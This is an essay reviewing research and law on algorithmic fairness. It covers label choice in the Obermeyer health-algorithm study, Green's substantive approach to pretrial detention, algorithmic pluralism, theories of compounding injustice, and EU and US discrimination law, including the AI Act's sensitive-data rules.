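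Several of Lundgard's questions help in judging a measure. Does it capture something people want for its own sake, or only a means to it? Does it account for differences between people and their surroundings? Can the public understand and verify it? The public can easily understand and verify an approval rate, but approval is only a means to what borrowers want, and the rate ignores differences in their circumstances. A survey of whether borrowers managed to open a business, and what stopped those who did not, would be more informative but much harder to check.

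Lundgard proposes a five-step process, with public participation, for putting capabilities into practice. A lender could learn from it that wheelchair users need larger loans because accessible premises cost more. The lender would still have to turn such findings into something a model can predict, and a capability that depends on a city's pavements may not appear in any applicant's record.

Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, also looks beyond individual applicants, arguing that unfairness can arise from how people are connected or compared. An app that directs everyone along the quickest route could take passing trade away from a whole neighbourhood's shops, even though no single recommendation looks unfair. Ferrara proposes ways to reduce such effects in networks and rankings. These methods come closer than approval rates do to measuring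 the social hierarchy that concerned MacKinnon, but they don't measure it directly, because "structural" here refers to relationships of any kind.

Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, classifies the feedback loops through which a model's decisions affect its later data, and finds that some constraints meant to increase fairness leave certain subgroups much worse off. Baumann also worked with Allegheny County in the United States on a system that helps officials offer rental assistance to people before they ask for it. Because this model is meant to find people who need help, better predictions can themselves help disadvantaged people, provided that the model predicts the right thing.

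### Changing what the model predicts

The best evidence that the choice of target label matters comes from a health programme with a similar purpose. American health systems use commercial algorithms to select patients with complex needs for extra nursing and appointments. By industry estimates, such tools assess about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that one widely used algorithm underestimated the needs of Black patients because it predicted the cost of their care instead of how ill they were.

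The full study, which appears in Stoyanovich and Wood's university course reader *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, covers 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one academic hospital. The algorithm did not use race, and its scores were well calibrated for cost, meaning that Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. But at the score that automatically qualified patients for the programme, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. The health system spent about $1,800 less a year on a Black patient than on a white patient with the same number of conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for this gap, including poverty, distrust of doctors and discrimination.

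An error-free prediction of cost would therefore satisfy every bias-preserving measure and still pass over sicker Black patients. To see how much the label mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the same kind of data and compared the 3% of patients with the highest risk scores from each.

| Target label | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|
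| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% |
| Avoidable costs, such as emergency visits | 21.0% | 14.2% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% |

Predicting illness nearly doubled the Black share of the patients who would qualify automatically, although none of the models used race. The price was that the model became somewhat worse at finding expensive patients, which matters to an insurer that wants to save money but less to a programme meant for the sick. (The abstract gives a more dramatic figure, a rise from 17.7% to 46.5%. It comes from a simulation that replaced healthier white patients with sicker Black ones until the two groups were equally ill at the cutoff, so it is not the result of changing the label.)

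Doctors did little to correct the original algorithm. They made the final decisions about enrolment, and 19.2% of the patients they enrolled were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if they had chosen at random among patients with similar scores.

The manufacturer confirmed the bias in national data on more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a label that combined cost with health, which reduced the bias by 86% on one measure. These results show which patients a model would select, but not how many got better care.

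*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* describes the fault as a mismatch between the target and its proxy, and argues that cost would have passed an ordinary validity check as a reliable measure. A count of chronic conditions also has weaknesses, since people who rarely see a doctor have fewer diagnoses. Obermeyer and colleagues partly addressed this by looking at laboratory results, which also showed that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same scores.

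Changing the label worked here because the health systems already wanted to help the sickest patients and had measured the wrong thing. A lender can correct some similar mistakes, for example by counting the informal loans that immigrants repay. But if people in B default because they lose insecure jobs, the label is accurate. The lender could instead predict whether a loan would leave each applicant better off. That would protect some of them from debts they cannot repay, but they would still have neither the loan nor a secure job.

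## Should inequality be corrected in the model or in the institutions around it?

Green thinks reformers should start with the institutions around a decision and only then ask whether a model can help. He expects models to be limited because substantive equality concerns relations between social groups, while a model covers only the moment when someone makes a decision about a person. Changing a lender's model, for example, cannot make anyone's job more secure. Green also opposes turning substantive equality into another metric, which he thinks would narrow and distort it.

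### A court that never guesses wrong

Green's main example is pretrial detention in the United States. In ProPublica's COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. A risk tool that never made a mistake would flag exactly those people, and so would satisfy both equalized odds and predictive parity. But if judges detained everyone it flagged, they would still jail a larger share of Black defendants than of white defendants. Being jailed would also raise those defendants' risk of conviction and make it harder for them to find work afterwards.

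Green attributes only part of the gap to biased arrests. He accepts that Black defendants reoffend at higher rates and attributes this to past and present discrimination. An accurate tool would therefore penalize Black communities a second time for conditions that discrimination created.

Green's argument is a strong objection to any bias-preserving metric. Demographic parity is not bias-preserving, and the imaginary court would fail it. But the court could satisfy demographic parity by detaining more white defendants, which would address neither the causes of crime nor the harm of jail. So the argument counts against every measure that assesses only one decision.

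That argument is less convincing against measurement in general. Most fairness measures compare how a model treats people who are alike in what the decision maker cares about, such as repayment. In *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Kasy and Abebe (2020) instead ask how introducing a model changes inequality in what the affected people care about, such as income or days in jail. They consider inequality across the whole population and within groups as well as between them. On this approach, unequal treatment can count as an improvement if it offsets an existing inequality.

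Statistics about income or jail time still leave out part of what Green means by hierarchy, such as whether people can refuse an employer or complain about a police officer. But reformers will need such statistics to find out whether a reform has worked.

### Two older dilemmas

Legal scholars had met similar conflicts before computer scientists did. Green borrows one of them, Martha Minow's dilemma of difference. Treating everyone alike can preserve the effects of past differences, while special treatment can stigmatise the people who receive it. For example, a deaf pupil falls behind if her school teaches her exactly like her classmates, but she is singled out if it sends her to a separate room.

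Joseph Fishkin makes another argument. If a college judges applicants only by how they perform when they apply, it carries forward the inequality of their schools. Trying to compensate never fully removes that inequality, and it sets applicants against each other over a fixed number of places.

Green compares these dilemmas to the conflict between fairness metrics. Holding everyone to one standard of risk resembles treating everyone alike, and using separate thresholds to equalise error rates resembles special treatment. (The comparison is loose, because equalized odds does not depend on which group is disadvantaged.) He argues that each choice looks inescapable only because people treat everything around the decision as fixed. He draws two ways out from Minow, Fishkin and Elizabeth Anderson.

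The relational response reduces the disparities that influence a decision. If all the pupils learned sign language, the school would no longer have to choose between ignoring the deaf pupil's deafness and separating her from the class. For college admissions, Green suggests sharing educational resources more equally and valuing skills beyond those that dominant groups usually promote.

The structural response makes less depend on the decision. College admission causes bitter disputes partly because a degree is one of the few reliable routes to a comfortable life. If people had other reliable routes, a rejection would do less damage. In the lending example, the relational response would mean more secure jobs for group B, while the structural response might mean paying for training with grants so that people needed fewer loans.

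Green turns these ideas into three steps:

1. Diagnose the inequality. Do the disparities in the data reflect a social hierarchy? Does the decision make that hierarchy worse?
2. Look for relational and structural reforms that would address what the diagnosis found.
3. Ask whether an algorithm could support those reforms, and accept that the answer may be no.

If the answer to both diagnostic questions is no, Green thinks the usual formal methods are enough. This would probably be true of a gym that predicts which members will miss a class and sends them a reminder. He expects it to be true of high-stakes decisions much less often.

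### Pretrial reform, step by step

Green answers yes to both questions for pretrial detention, arguing that the gap in reoffending reflects racial hierarchy and that detention deepens that hierarchy by taking away people's freedom and prospects.

His relational reforms aim to weaken the link between race and risk. He cites research finding that access to education, welfare or affordable housing reduces crime, and he would decriminalise conduct that legislators originally criminalised to subjugate minorities. His structural reforms aim to weaken the link between risk and punishment. Courts could detain fewer people whatever their risk, respond to high risk with social and material support, and limit the damage detention does to a defendant's case and career.

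In the last step, Green finds several uses for algorithms. Governments have used them to widen access to education, welfare and housing, and several US states use them to speed up clearing criminal records. Statistical analysis helped campaigners document the effects of stop-and-frisk. A court could use risk predictions to decide whom to help, or adopt a broader definition of risk that includes the harm detention does to defendants and their communities. The broader definition would probably make detention look less prudent in many cases.

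The evidence behind this programme dates mostly from 2018 to 2020 and varies in strength. Green relies on a 2018 study by Dobbie and colleagues for the claim that detention has no net effect on future crime, because it prevents some offences while defendants are in jail but makes them more likely to offend later. Suppose detaining 100 people prevents ten offences before trial and causes ten afterwards. Releasing them would leave the total unchanged, but the offences would come sooner and have different victims. Even if the average effect is zero, detaining some defendants may prevent a lot of crime. So the finding undermines the claim that detention makes the public safer overall, but it does not establish that a court could safely release everyone.

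Green also reports that several jurisdictions stopped seeking detention for people arrested for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies, and observed no increase in reoffending. This is encouraging for minor charges, but it is little evidence about defendants charged with violence, who are the hardest cases for his proposal. Reoffending rises and falls for many reasons, so the lack of an increase does not prove that the policy had no effect on it.

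The case against relying on risk tools is stronger. According to the studies Green cites, these tools have not reliably reduced crime, and they have not increased releases as much as their supporters expected. This is largely because judges respond to the recommendations in punitive and racially biased ways. These responses are also a problem for Green, because the same judges would apply many of his structural reforms unless legislators took the decision away from them, for example by forbidding detention for certain charges.

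### Has the theorem gone away?

Calibration and equal error rates conflict when base rates differ and prediction is imperfect. Green says that his approach escapes this "impossibility of fairness", but that claim needs some care.

The relational response relies on one of the theorem's exceptions, equal base rates. If reforms made base rates equal, the conflict would disappear, and if they only narrowed the gap between base rates, it would shrink. In the lending example, the false positive rates are 40% for group A and 11% for group B. If more secure jobs raised B's base rate from 30% to 45%, and nothing else in Chouldechova's formula changed, B's false positive rate would rise to 22%, which is closer to A's but still well below it.

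The structural response changes how much harm a mismatch in error rates does, but the theorem still holds. In the earlier COMPAS example, a higher-risk rating meant 30 extra days in jail, so Black defendants who would not reoffend spent about six more days there, on average, than white defendants who would not reoffend. If the rating meant ten extra days, the average gap would be about two days, even though the error rates would be the same. Similarly, a court that stopped detaining people for misdemeanours would still face the conflict whenever it predicted risk for a more serious charge.

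*What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?* also argues that a tool that selects people for help remains subject to the theorem, but that unequal errors may trouble us less when the result is help instead of punishment. This is true for people the tool selects by mistake, who get help they did not need, but not for those it misses, such as the sicker Black patients in Obermeyer and colleagues' study of a health algorithm.

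At one point Green makes a more modest claim, that without hierarchies or harmful decisions the conflict would not arise or "would not be so concerning". This is easier to defend than the claim that we can escape the theorem. The theorem limits what a court can do while it sorts people by predicted risk, but Green is right that legislators can change how often courts do this and what happens to the people they rank as risky.

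In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) goes further and argues that the whole debate about making algorithms fair is misdirected. In his view, an algorithm's statistical properties have at best an unclear relationship with what happens to people, so we have to examine its organisational and political setting. The fact that judges ignored or misused risk scores supports his view. The health algorithm is a partial counterexample, because a statistical comparison revealed its bias and pointed to a better target label.

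### More than one way through

Fishkin's own remedy is to multiply the routes to a good life. Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Pluralism*, apply it to automated decisions. In their version of the warrior society, every child attends a warrior academy from birth. All the children get the same preparation, but a gifted musician with a weak arm still has no future, because the society rewards only one kind of talent.

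Fishkin calls a narrow place in the structure of opportunity a bottleneck. Its severity depends on how many people and opportunities it affects and on how strictly it controls access to them. It is legitimate if it is well justified. Jain and colleagues argue that a severe bottleneck can justify intervention even when it is legitimate. An accurate hiring test, for instance, becomes more worrying if every employer uses it.

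They distinguish five things that could vary between automated decisions: the components of the models, the criteria, the procedures, the decision makers, and the opportunities that different kinds of people actually get. In their view, only variety in opportunities is essential, and the rest matter if they help produce it. They imagine a rich society where one algorithm gives 99% of people a good life and excludes a different 1% each year. This society has only one decision maker and one criterion, yet nearly everyone has repeated chances. By contrast, ten employers that buy the same software offer a rejected applicant only one real chance. According to Jain and colleagues, over 60% of Fortune 100 companies use the same service to screen résumés.

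Suppose five employers each interview 64% of the applicants from group A and 32% of those from group B, the same rates at which the example lender approves loans. The table shows how many of every 100 applicants get no interview from any of the five.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| All five employers use the same tool | 36 | 68 |
| Five tools make independent choices | Fewer than 1 | About 15 |

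The employers hold the same number of interviews in both cases, but independent tools spread them among far more people. Both groups benefit, and group B gains more in absolute terms. However, group B is still disadvantaged, because every employer interviews applicants from A at twice the rate of applicants from B, and nearly everyone left without an interview now belongs to B. Real tools are also unlikely to be independent, because different employers value many of the same qualifications.

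No single employer can see this problem. A company may think it harmless to reject people with gaps in their employment history, without knowing that all its competitors do the same to people who stopped work to care for a child. Jain and colleagues therefore want regulators to audit whole sectors to find out who gets rejected everywhere. Where one algorithm dominates, they suggest choosing partly at random among candidates it cannot reliably tell apart.

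Employers may lose little by using different tools. If they all rank candidates the same way, they compete for the same few people, and the overall quality of hiring can fall even when the shared tool is the most accurate one available. In lending, by contrast, five independent lenders would give more people a first loan, but most of the people in group B who had previously found no lender would default.

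### Who chooses the goal?

All these reforms require somebody to decide what a model is for. Kasy and Abebe show how easily fairness measures hide that choice. They describe a decision maker who maximises

E[W · (M − c)]

where W is 1 for people who get the favourable decision and 0 for everyone else, M is "merit", c is the cost of a favourable decision, and E is the average over all applicants. Merit here means whatever serves the decision maker, such as a worker's productivity. If an employer could predict it perfectly, and hired everyone whose merit exceeded the cost, the result would satisfy predictive parity whenever merit is a yes-or-no matter. The employer's hiring would then count as fair because it maximised profit. Only departures from profit would count as discrimination.

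Kasy and Abebe therefore ask who gets to pick the objective, and they connect this to who owns and controls the data and the algorithm. They also propose working backwards from decisions to the welfare weights that would justify them. Suppose a lender can make only one more loan. The loan would be worth 100 to an applicant with an insecure job and 50 to an applicant with a secure one, and the lender gives it to the secure applicant. A public official who made that choice to increase welfare would have to value each unit of benefit to the secure applicant at least twice as much as a unit to the insecure one. The calculation shows whose interests the lender's policy serves, even if the lender never thought about welfare.

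Green wants the public to have a say in whether to use an algorithm at all, as well as in the choice of metric. Public involvement is urgent for his own method because it depends so heavily on diagnosing hierarchy. He acknowledges that people disagree about what proves a hierarchy exists, and that supporters of formal methods tend to find none even in pretrial detention. He proposes giving disadvantaged communities a significant voice in the diagnosis. That may not be enough, since Amsterdam overruled its own council of benefit recipients.

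*What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?* points out that this arrangement suits governments better than companies. Voters can argue over what a court should do about racial hierarchy. A bank may lack the expertise to analyse how its loans affect social hierarchies and have no reason to pay for the analysis.

### Making an old wrong worse

Even a bank that could do all this might object that it did not create the inequality. The most developed answer comes from Hellman (2020), in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*. She sets aside the duties to build a fairer society and to compensate victims, and asks how past injustice should affect the way we deal with its victims now. Her principle is that we have a moral reason not to compound an injustice. A decision maker does this when two conditions hold:

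- it takes the injustice, or its immediate effects, as a reason for acting
- its action makes the harm of that injustice greater or more lasting

Hellman's clearest case is a life insurer that charges Amy more because she is a victim of domestic abuse, which puts her at greater risk of dying. The price accurately reflects her risk, but Amy now pays more because of what her abuser did. In a less direct case, an employer rejects Aliyah because she lacks skills that her underfunded school never taught her. Hellman considers the employer less responsible than the state but still partly responsible, because it chooses its own hiring criteria and knows that some applicants had an unjust start.

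Hellman also describes a lender that stops using salary to judge applicants because employers discriminate by race, and uses credit history, health and marital status instead. Darnell, a Black applicant, may do badly on these too, since low pay and discrimination can affect all three. More data can therefore reproduce the same injustice through other variables. More accurate data will not help either if they correctly record the effects of discrimination on him.

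Other reasons can outweigh the principle. Hellman thinks, for example, that someone may leave an abusive partner even if that partner was once a victim of abuse. She allows that in hiring and lending the principle may help only applicants who fall just short of the standard. It also gives a lender no reason to grant a loan that would leave the borrower worse off, because refusing such a loan does not add to the harm. The applicants with the strongest claims are therefore those who would probably benefit from a loan but are slightly too risky to be profitable.

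### The person's history or the society's pattern?

Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, agrees that accurate decisions can be wrong but rejects Hellman's explanation. He thinks the problem is "patterned inequality", where advantages follow visible social lines such as race or sex. Such patterns do damage that equally large but scattered inequalities do not:

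- Employers use race as a shortcut for skill. People who expect rejection then have less reason to acquire skills, which keeps the shortcut accurate.
- Where people live and socialise mainly within their own group, one person's misfortune also reduces the opportunities of friends and neighbours.
- Stigma makes the rest of society less sympathetic. Eidelson contrasts the American response to crack cocaine in Black communities with the response to opioids in white ones.

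Accurate prediction tends to preserve the pattern. Even people from a disadvantaged group who would do very well often look less promising beforehand, because they have less in common with people who succeeded in the past. Eidelson is concerned with how a decision will affect the pattern, so his argument would be just as strong if the pattern had come about innocently.

To test Hellman's principle, Eidelson imagines a state that uses a personality test to decide which prisoners to release early. One prisoner fails because child abuse made him more violent. The state cares only about violence, and would use the same test in a world without child abuse. Eidelson thinks the state owes this prisoner exactly what it owes others who are equally badly off, dangerous and responsible for their situation. He thinks Amy's case makes us uncomfortable because the insurer burdens someone who is already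 badly off through no fault of her own, and because it seems to condone the abuse by making use of it. He sees nothing left for Hellman's principle to explain once we account for these concerns and for patterned inequality.

Hellman stands by her view and, as Eidelson reports, suggests that their intuitions may simply differ. An advantage of her account is that Darnell can complain that the lender wronged him. Under Eidelson's account, the main objection is to the lender's effect on society, and Darnell benefits from a remedy because helping him improves the pattern. But Eidelson's test is more practical for someone designing a model, because a lender can seldom find out why a particular person has a poor credit history, whereas it can estimate how a policy would affect group B.

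Relaxing decision criteria to help a disadvantaged group might have bad effects. Eidelson gives the example of a bank that relaxes its mortgage criteria to lend to more Black applicants, many of whom then lose their homes. If the relaxed criteria set back the effort to reduce patterned inequality, his argument would favour the stricter ones, even though they produce a larger racial gap in lending.

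### Taxes and schools

Examples like this support a division of labour in which banks assess risk and governments correct injustice through taxation, welfare and schooling. Eidelson gives one of the better arguments for this division, though he does not defend it. If we mainly want to help the worst off, an employer might do more good by hiring as efficiently as possible and spending the savings on them. Rules that help borderline candidates usually miss the people in greatest need, because those people are not close to getting the job.

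Doubling the example lender's loans to group B would be expensive and would leave at least 26 more people in default. The same money, paid as grants, would help people in B without putting anyone in debt. Taxation would also spread the cost across everyone who can afford to contribute, instead of placing it on whichever company receives the application.

One reply is that governments have not done their part. Green describes American education policy as still shaped by racial hierarchy, and a lender that saves money by refusing to lend to group B has no obligation to turn the savings into grants. Telling Aliyah that the state should have funded her school gives her neither skills nor a job. If everyone who meets her can pass responsibility to the state, and the state does nothing, she suffers all the harm from a wrong that others committed.

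This reply shows that private decision makers cannot always treat inherited injustice as someone else's responsibility, but not that they must correct all of it. What they owe plausibly depends on their part in the injustice, their ability to correct it and the burden of doing so. A court has the weakest excuse for not acting, because it belongs to the state that tolerated the injustice and can impose the gravest harm, though it must also protect possible victims. An employer can often train someone who lacks a skill. A bank can count informal loans, offer better terms to borderline applicants and avoid ruinous interest rates, but it cannot provide the secure job that would make a larger loan safe.

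Competition limits what a single insurer can do. An insurer that charged abuse victims the ordinary price would have to raise everyone else's premiums a little, and would then lose customers to insurers that did not. Hellman concludes that insurers may be able to afford the right choice only if a law binds all of them, and she notes that many American states have passed such a law.

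## Which kind of equality does the law require?

Discrimination laws in the European Union and the United States already bind a lender and its competitors. Both systems have one rule about how a decision maker treats people and another about how its decisions affect groups. The EU and US rules look similar as written, but the US government has recently turned against its rule about effects on groups.

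### Treatment and effects

EU law distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues, 2023) explains that direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably on grounds of a protected characteristic, and that the law excuses it only in a few listed cases. Indirect discrimination means applying an apparently neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. A decision maker can defend such a rule by showing that it is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. In the *Kalliri* case, for example, the police required recruits to be at least 1.70 metres tall. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, treated this as indirect discrimination because it excluded far more women than men.

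American law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment is intentional discrimination, and a rule that openly uses race generally counts as intentional even if its author means well. The Supreme Court first recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971, as Greenberg Traurig's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability* recounts. The company required a school diploma and test scores that kept Black workers out of better jobs, without showing that either requirement was related to the work. In a typical case, the claimant first shows that a practice produces a gap between groups, and the defendant then shows a business need for it. The claimant can still win by identifying an alternative that meets the same need with a smaller gap.

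| | Concerned with | Can a good reason excuse it? | Closest ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct discrimination (EU) | Treatment, whatever the intent | Rarely | Formal equality |
| Indirect discrimination (EU) | Effects | Yes, if the rule is proportionate | Substantive equality |
| Disparate treatment (US) | Intentional treatment | Rarely | Formal equality |
| Disparate impact (US) | Effects | Yes, if it meets a business need | Substantive equality, in part |

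The match between disparate impact and substantive equality is the loosest, because some American lawyers see disparate impact mainly as a way to catch concealed intent, which would make it a tool of formal equality.

EU law also covers less than its aims suggest. In access to goods and services, Weerts and colleagues note, the EU's directives protect people only by sex and by racial or ethnic origin. If groups A and B were rich and poor applicants, the example lender's 64% and 32% approval rates would raise no question under them at all. (National laws can go further.)

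Models rely heavily on proxies, so it matters when using a proxy counts as direct discrimination. In *Dekker*, the Court treated discrimination against pregnant women as direct sex discrimination because pregnancy and sex are inseparable. In *Jyske Finans*, a lender made customers born outside the EU go through an extra identity check, and the Court did not consider country of birth inseparable from ethnic origin. Amazon once developed a recruitment model that marked down applicants who had attended a women's college. Weerts and colleagues are unsure how the Court would classify such a model. If the discrimination were direct, the company could not defend the model by proving it accurate.

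### What is EU law trying to achieve?

Wachter and colleagues argue that the aim of EU non-discrimination law is substantive equality, citing decisions of the Court of Justice and a broad consensus among legal scholars. The law bans indirect discrimination because identical treatment can leave old disadvantages in place. A model that makes no errors satisfies a bias-preserving metric however unequal the labels are. Where that inequality is known and unjustified, they argue, decisions based on such a metric can put a protected group at a particular disadvantage. That is enough for a prima facie case, which the court will accept unless the decision maker justifies the disparity.

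They consider bias-preserving metrics sufficient where the labels are certain, as with a biopsy result, or where someone has already justified the disparity in law. In other cases they recommend a bias-transforming metric. They do not claim that using a bias-preserving metric in those cases is illegal, but they advise anyone who still prefers one to prepare a justification in advance.

Suppose B is an ethnic minority. The example lender approves B's members half as often as A's, which might well be enough to start a case. The lender would answer that it lends to people who are likely to repay. Wachter and colleagues accept that this could be a legitimate aim, since it also protects applicants from loans they cannot afford, but they leave open whether banks should have to use other criteria as well. So the lender would have to explain its approval rates under their argument, but it may not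 make any more loans as a result.

It is also unclear what the law's purpose requires a lender to do. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that courts have spelled out active duties in only a few areas, such as reasonable accommodation for disabled people. Some scholars infer a wider duty to prevent indirect discrimination, even for institutions that did not cause the inequality. Others complain that neither the legislature nor the Court has defined what substantive equality is supposed to achieve.

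### Comparing like with like

To show a court how large a disparity is, Wachter and colleagues had earlier proposed a measure called conditional demographic disparity. It starts from a simple comparison:

disparity = B's share of refusals − B's share of approvals

A positive result means B has more than its share of the refusals. The conditional version, like conditional demographic parity, compares only applicants who are alike in some chosen respect. Suppose the example lender offers car loans and business loans, and is much more cautious about business loans.

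| | Approved, A and B | Refused, A and B | B's share of approvals | B's share of refusals | Disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All loans | 64 and 32 | 36 and 68 | 33% | 65% | 32 points |
| Car loans | 60 and 20 | 20 and 10 | 25% | 33% | 8 points |
| Business loans | 4 and 12 | 16 and 58 | 75% | 78% | 3 points |

The disparity within each type of loan averages only 6 points when weighted by the number of applicants. Most of the original 32-point disparity arises because B's members more often apply for business loans, which the lender usually refuses.

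Discrimination might affect which type of loan people seek, for instance if people in B start businesses because employers will not hire them. A judge would still have to decide whether to accept the type of loan as an excuse, and how large a remaining gap is too large.

### Can a metric show that a model is legal?

Weerts and colleagues think that no metric or threshold can establish legality. The Court of Justice seldom relies on statistics, and when it does, it applies no consistent threshold. In *Seymour-Smith*, employees could claim compensation for dismissal only after two years' service, a condition that 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met. The Court thought that these figures did not, on the face of it, show a considerable difference.

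How much justification a gap needs can also depend on which group is better off. *YS v NK* concerned an austerity measure that cut large pensions and so mostly affected men. Advocate General Kokott, who advised the Court on the case, reasoned that more men were affected because men still earned more and held more of the senior posts. Since the cut did not add to the economic inequality between the sexes, she thought it needed less justification. Demographic parity would treat the gap as equally serious whichever sex was better off.

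This reasoning supports Wachter and colleagues' view of the law's purpose but gives developers no numerical target. The two groups disagree less than it may seem, since Wachter and colleagues also think that a disparity under a bias-transforming metric may need legal justification. But Weerts and colleagues find several purposes in discrimination law and think formal equality is enough for some of them. They also cite a prediction that courts will find most indirect discrimination by machine learning proportionate. If so, a bank could often defend a bias-preserving model by pointing to its accuracy. Weerts and colleagues reply that accuracy proves little when the labels mismeasure what matters. The health algorithm that predicted costs instead of illness was an example.

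The Court has been clearer about remedies. In *Cresco*, an Austrian case about a paid religious holiday, it held that an employer could not restore equality by taking the benefit away from those who had it. Until the legislature changed the rule, the employer had to extend the benefit to everyone. The case law therefore gives little support to a lender that responds to a finding of discrimination by halving A's loans. The Court has allowed positive action, such as hiring preferences for women, only if it is flexible. Separate thresholds that automatically favour one group resemble the strict quotas the Court has rejected.

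All this assumes that somebody brings a case, and rejected applicants rarely learn how a model treated other people. In 2022 a Dutch student complained that her university's exam software often failed to recognise her face, apparently because of her dark skin. Unlike a refused borrower, she could see the software fail. In an interim ruling, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights accepted her experience and published research on face recognition as prima facie evidence of discrimination. The university then had to show that it had not discriminated.

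### Sensitive data under the AI Act

Data protection law makes such problems harder to find, because the EU generally forbids organisations to process "special categories" of data, which include ethnicity, religion and health but not sex or age. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, created an exception. Article 10(5) let providers of high-risk systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness, use special-category data to detect and correct bias.

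The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced that provision with a new Article 4a. The change took effect on July 27, 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the Rules of AI*. Providers of high-risk systems may still use the data only where strictly necessary, and they must meet several conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
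- The provider secures the data, limits access to it and shares it with nobody else.
- It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the data.

The new article extends the permission, with the same safeguards, to organisations that use high-risk systems, such as a bank that buys a credit model, and to providers and users of other AI systems. In January 2026 the EU's data protection bodies urged lawmakers to limit the use of such data to what is strictly necessary, the National Law Review reports. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* describes the final agreement as reinstating that standard.

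Article 4a does not oblige the newly included organisations to look for bias. Providers of high-risk systems will have to do so, but the omnibus postponed many of the high-risk rules to 2027 and 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). So in late 2026, a developer may use ethnicity data to look for bias, but the AI Act does not yet require this. A separate omnibus proposal to amend the EU's general data protection law was still going through the legislative process in July 2026 (Addleshaw Goddard, 2026).

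The permission covers finding and correcting bias. It does not allow a bank to weigh an applicant's ethnicity in a loan decision, which the ban on direct discrimination would still forbid. The deletion rule protects privacy but could prevent later checks and repairs like those in Amsterdam and on the American kidney waiting list.

### Why separate thresholds are risky in the United States

Separate thresholds for A and B may be the most accurate way to narrow a gap in approval rates, but they are hard to defend in an American court because the lender openly treats two people with the same score differently by race.

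Congress settled the matter for employment tests in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. The Act wrote disparate impact into Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination, and forbade employers to adjust scores or use different cutoffs by race or sex. An employer may therefore be liable for unequal results but may not equalise them in the most direct way. It cannot always discard the test either. New Haven threw out a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done much better than Black ones. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, since the city lacked strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable for disparate impact.

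The Court went further in 2023, when it ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. It found the universities' goals too vague to measure and objected that, when places are limited, favouring some applicants by race means disfavouring others. A university may still consider what an applicant writes about how race has affected her life, as long as it treats her as an individual. A separate threshold for each group does not treat people as individuals, because it gives every member of a group the same fixed advantage, whatever their experience. The ruling applies to public bodies and institutions that receive federal funds, so it does not directly govern every private lender, but it makes any formula that uses race harder to defend.

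Daniel Ho and Alice Xiang looked for a safer legal basis in *Affirmative Algorithms* (2020). They argued that the admissions cases were a poor foundation for fair machine learning because the Court had already rejected fixed numerical weights for race. They turned instead to cases about government contracts, where courts have accepted explicit, numerical preferences that remedy discrimination by the public body concerned, provided there is specific evidence of that discrimination. In *Richmond v. Croson* (1989), the Court struck down a rule that reserved 30% of the value of city contracts for minority-owned firms, because the city had relied on discrimination in society at large and had not shown any in its own construction industry.

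Ho and Xiang conclude that an adjustment to a model should match the share of the disparity that the institution is responsible for. Suppose a public lender could show that its own past discrimination had caused 8 points of the 32-point gap between A's and B's approval rates. It could then defend an adjustment of about 8 points, but not one that also covered the 24 points caused by insecure jobs or poor schools.

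Their argument largely holds after the 2023 ruling, which still allows governments to remedy specific, identified instances of unlawful discrimination. But it supports only a narrow part of substantive equality, since most of the disadvantage among a lender's applicants began elsewhere. It also requires a causal estimate that few institutions could produce, and they have little reason to try, because the evidence would amount to admitting that they discriminated unlawfully.

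### The retreat from disparate impact

American regulators have since begun to abandon disparate impact as well. President Trump set this policy in Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (Federal Register, 2025), which he signed on April 23 of that year. The order appeals to "equality of opportunity, not equal outcomes" (Ballotpedia, *Executive Order*). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) argues that disparate-impact liability violates the Constitution because it pushes organisations to rebalance results by race.

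*Ricci* gives this argument some support, since New Haven discarded a test because of the race of the people who passed. But an employer can often reduce a disparity without treating anyone differently because of race. Duke Power could have dropped its diploma requirement for everybody, and would have lost nothing if diplomas were irrelevant to the work.

The order told federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority. *Trump's Executive Order*, by The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, reports that the order also pressed agencies to drop pending cases and revoked presidential approval of disparate-impact regulations under Title VI, which covers recipients of federal money. But an executive order cannot repeal a statute, so workers can still sue under Title VII.

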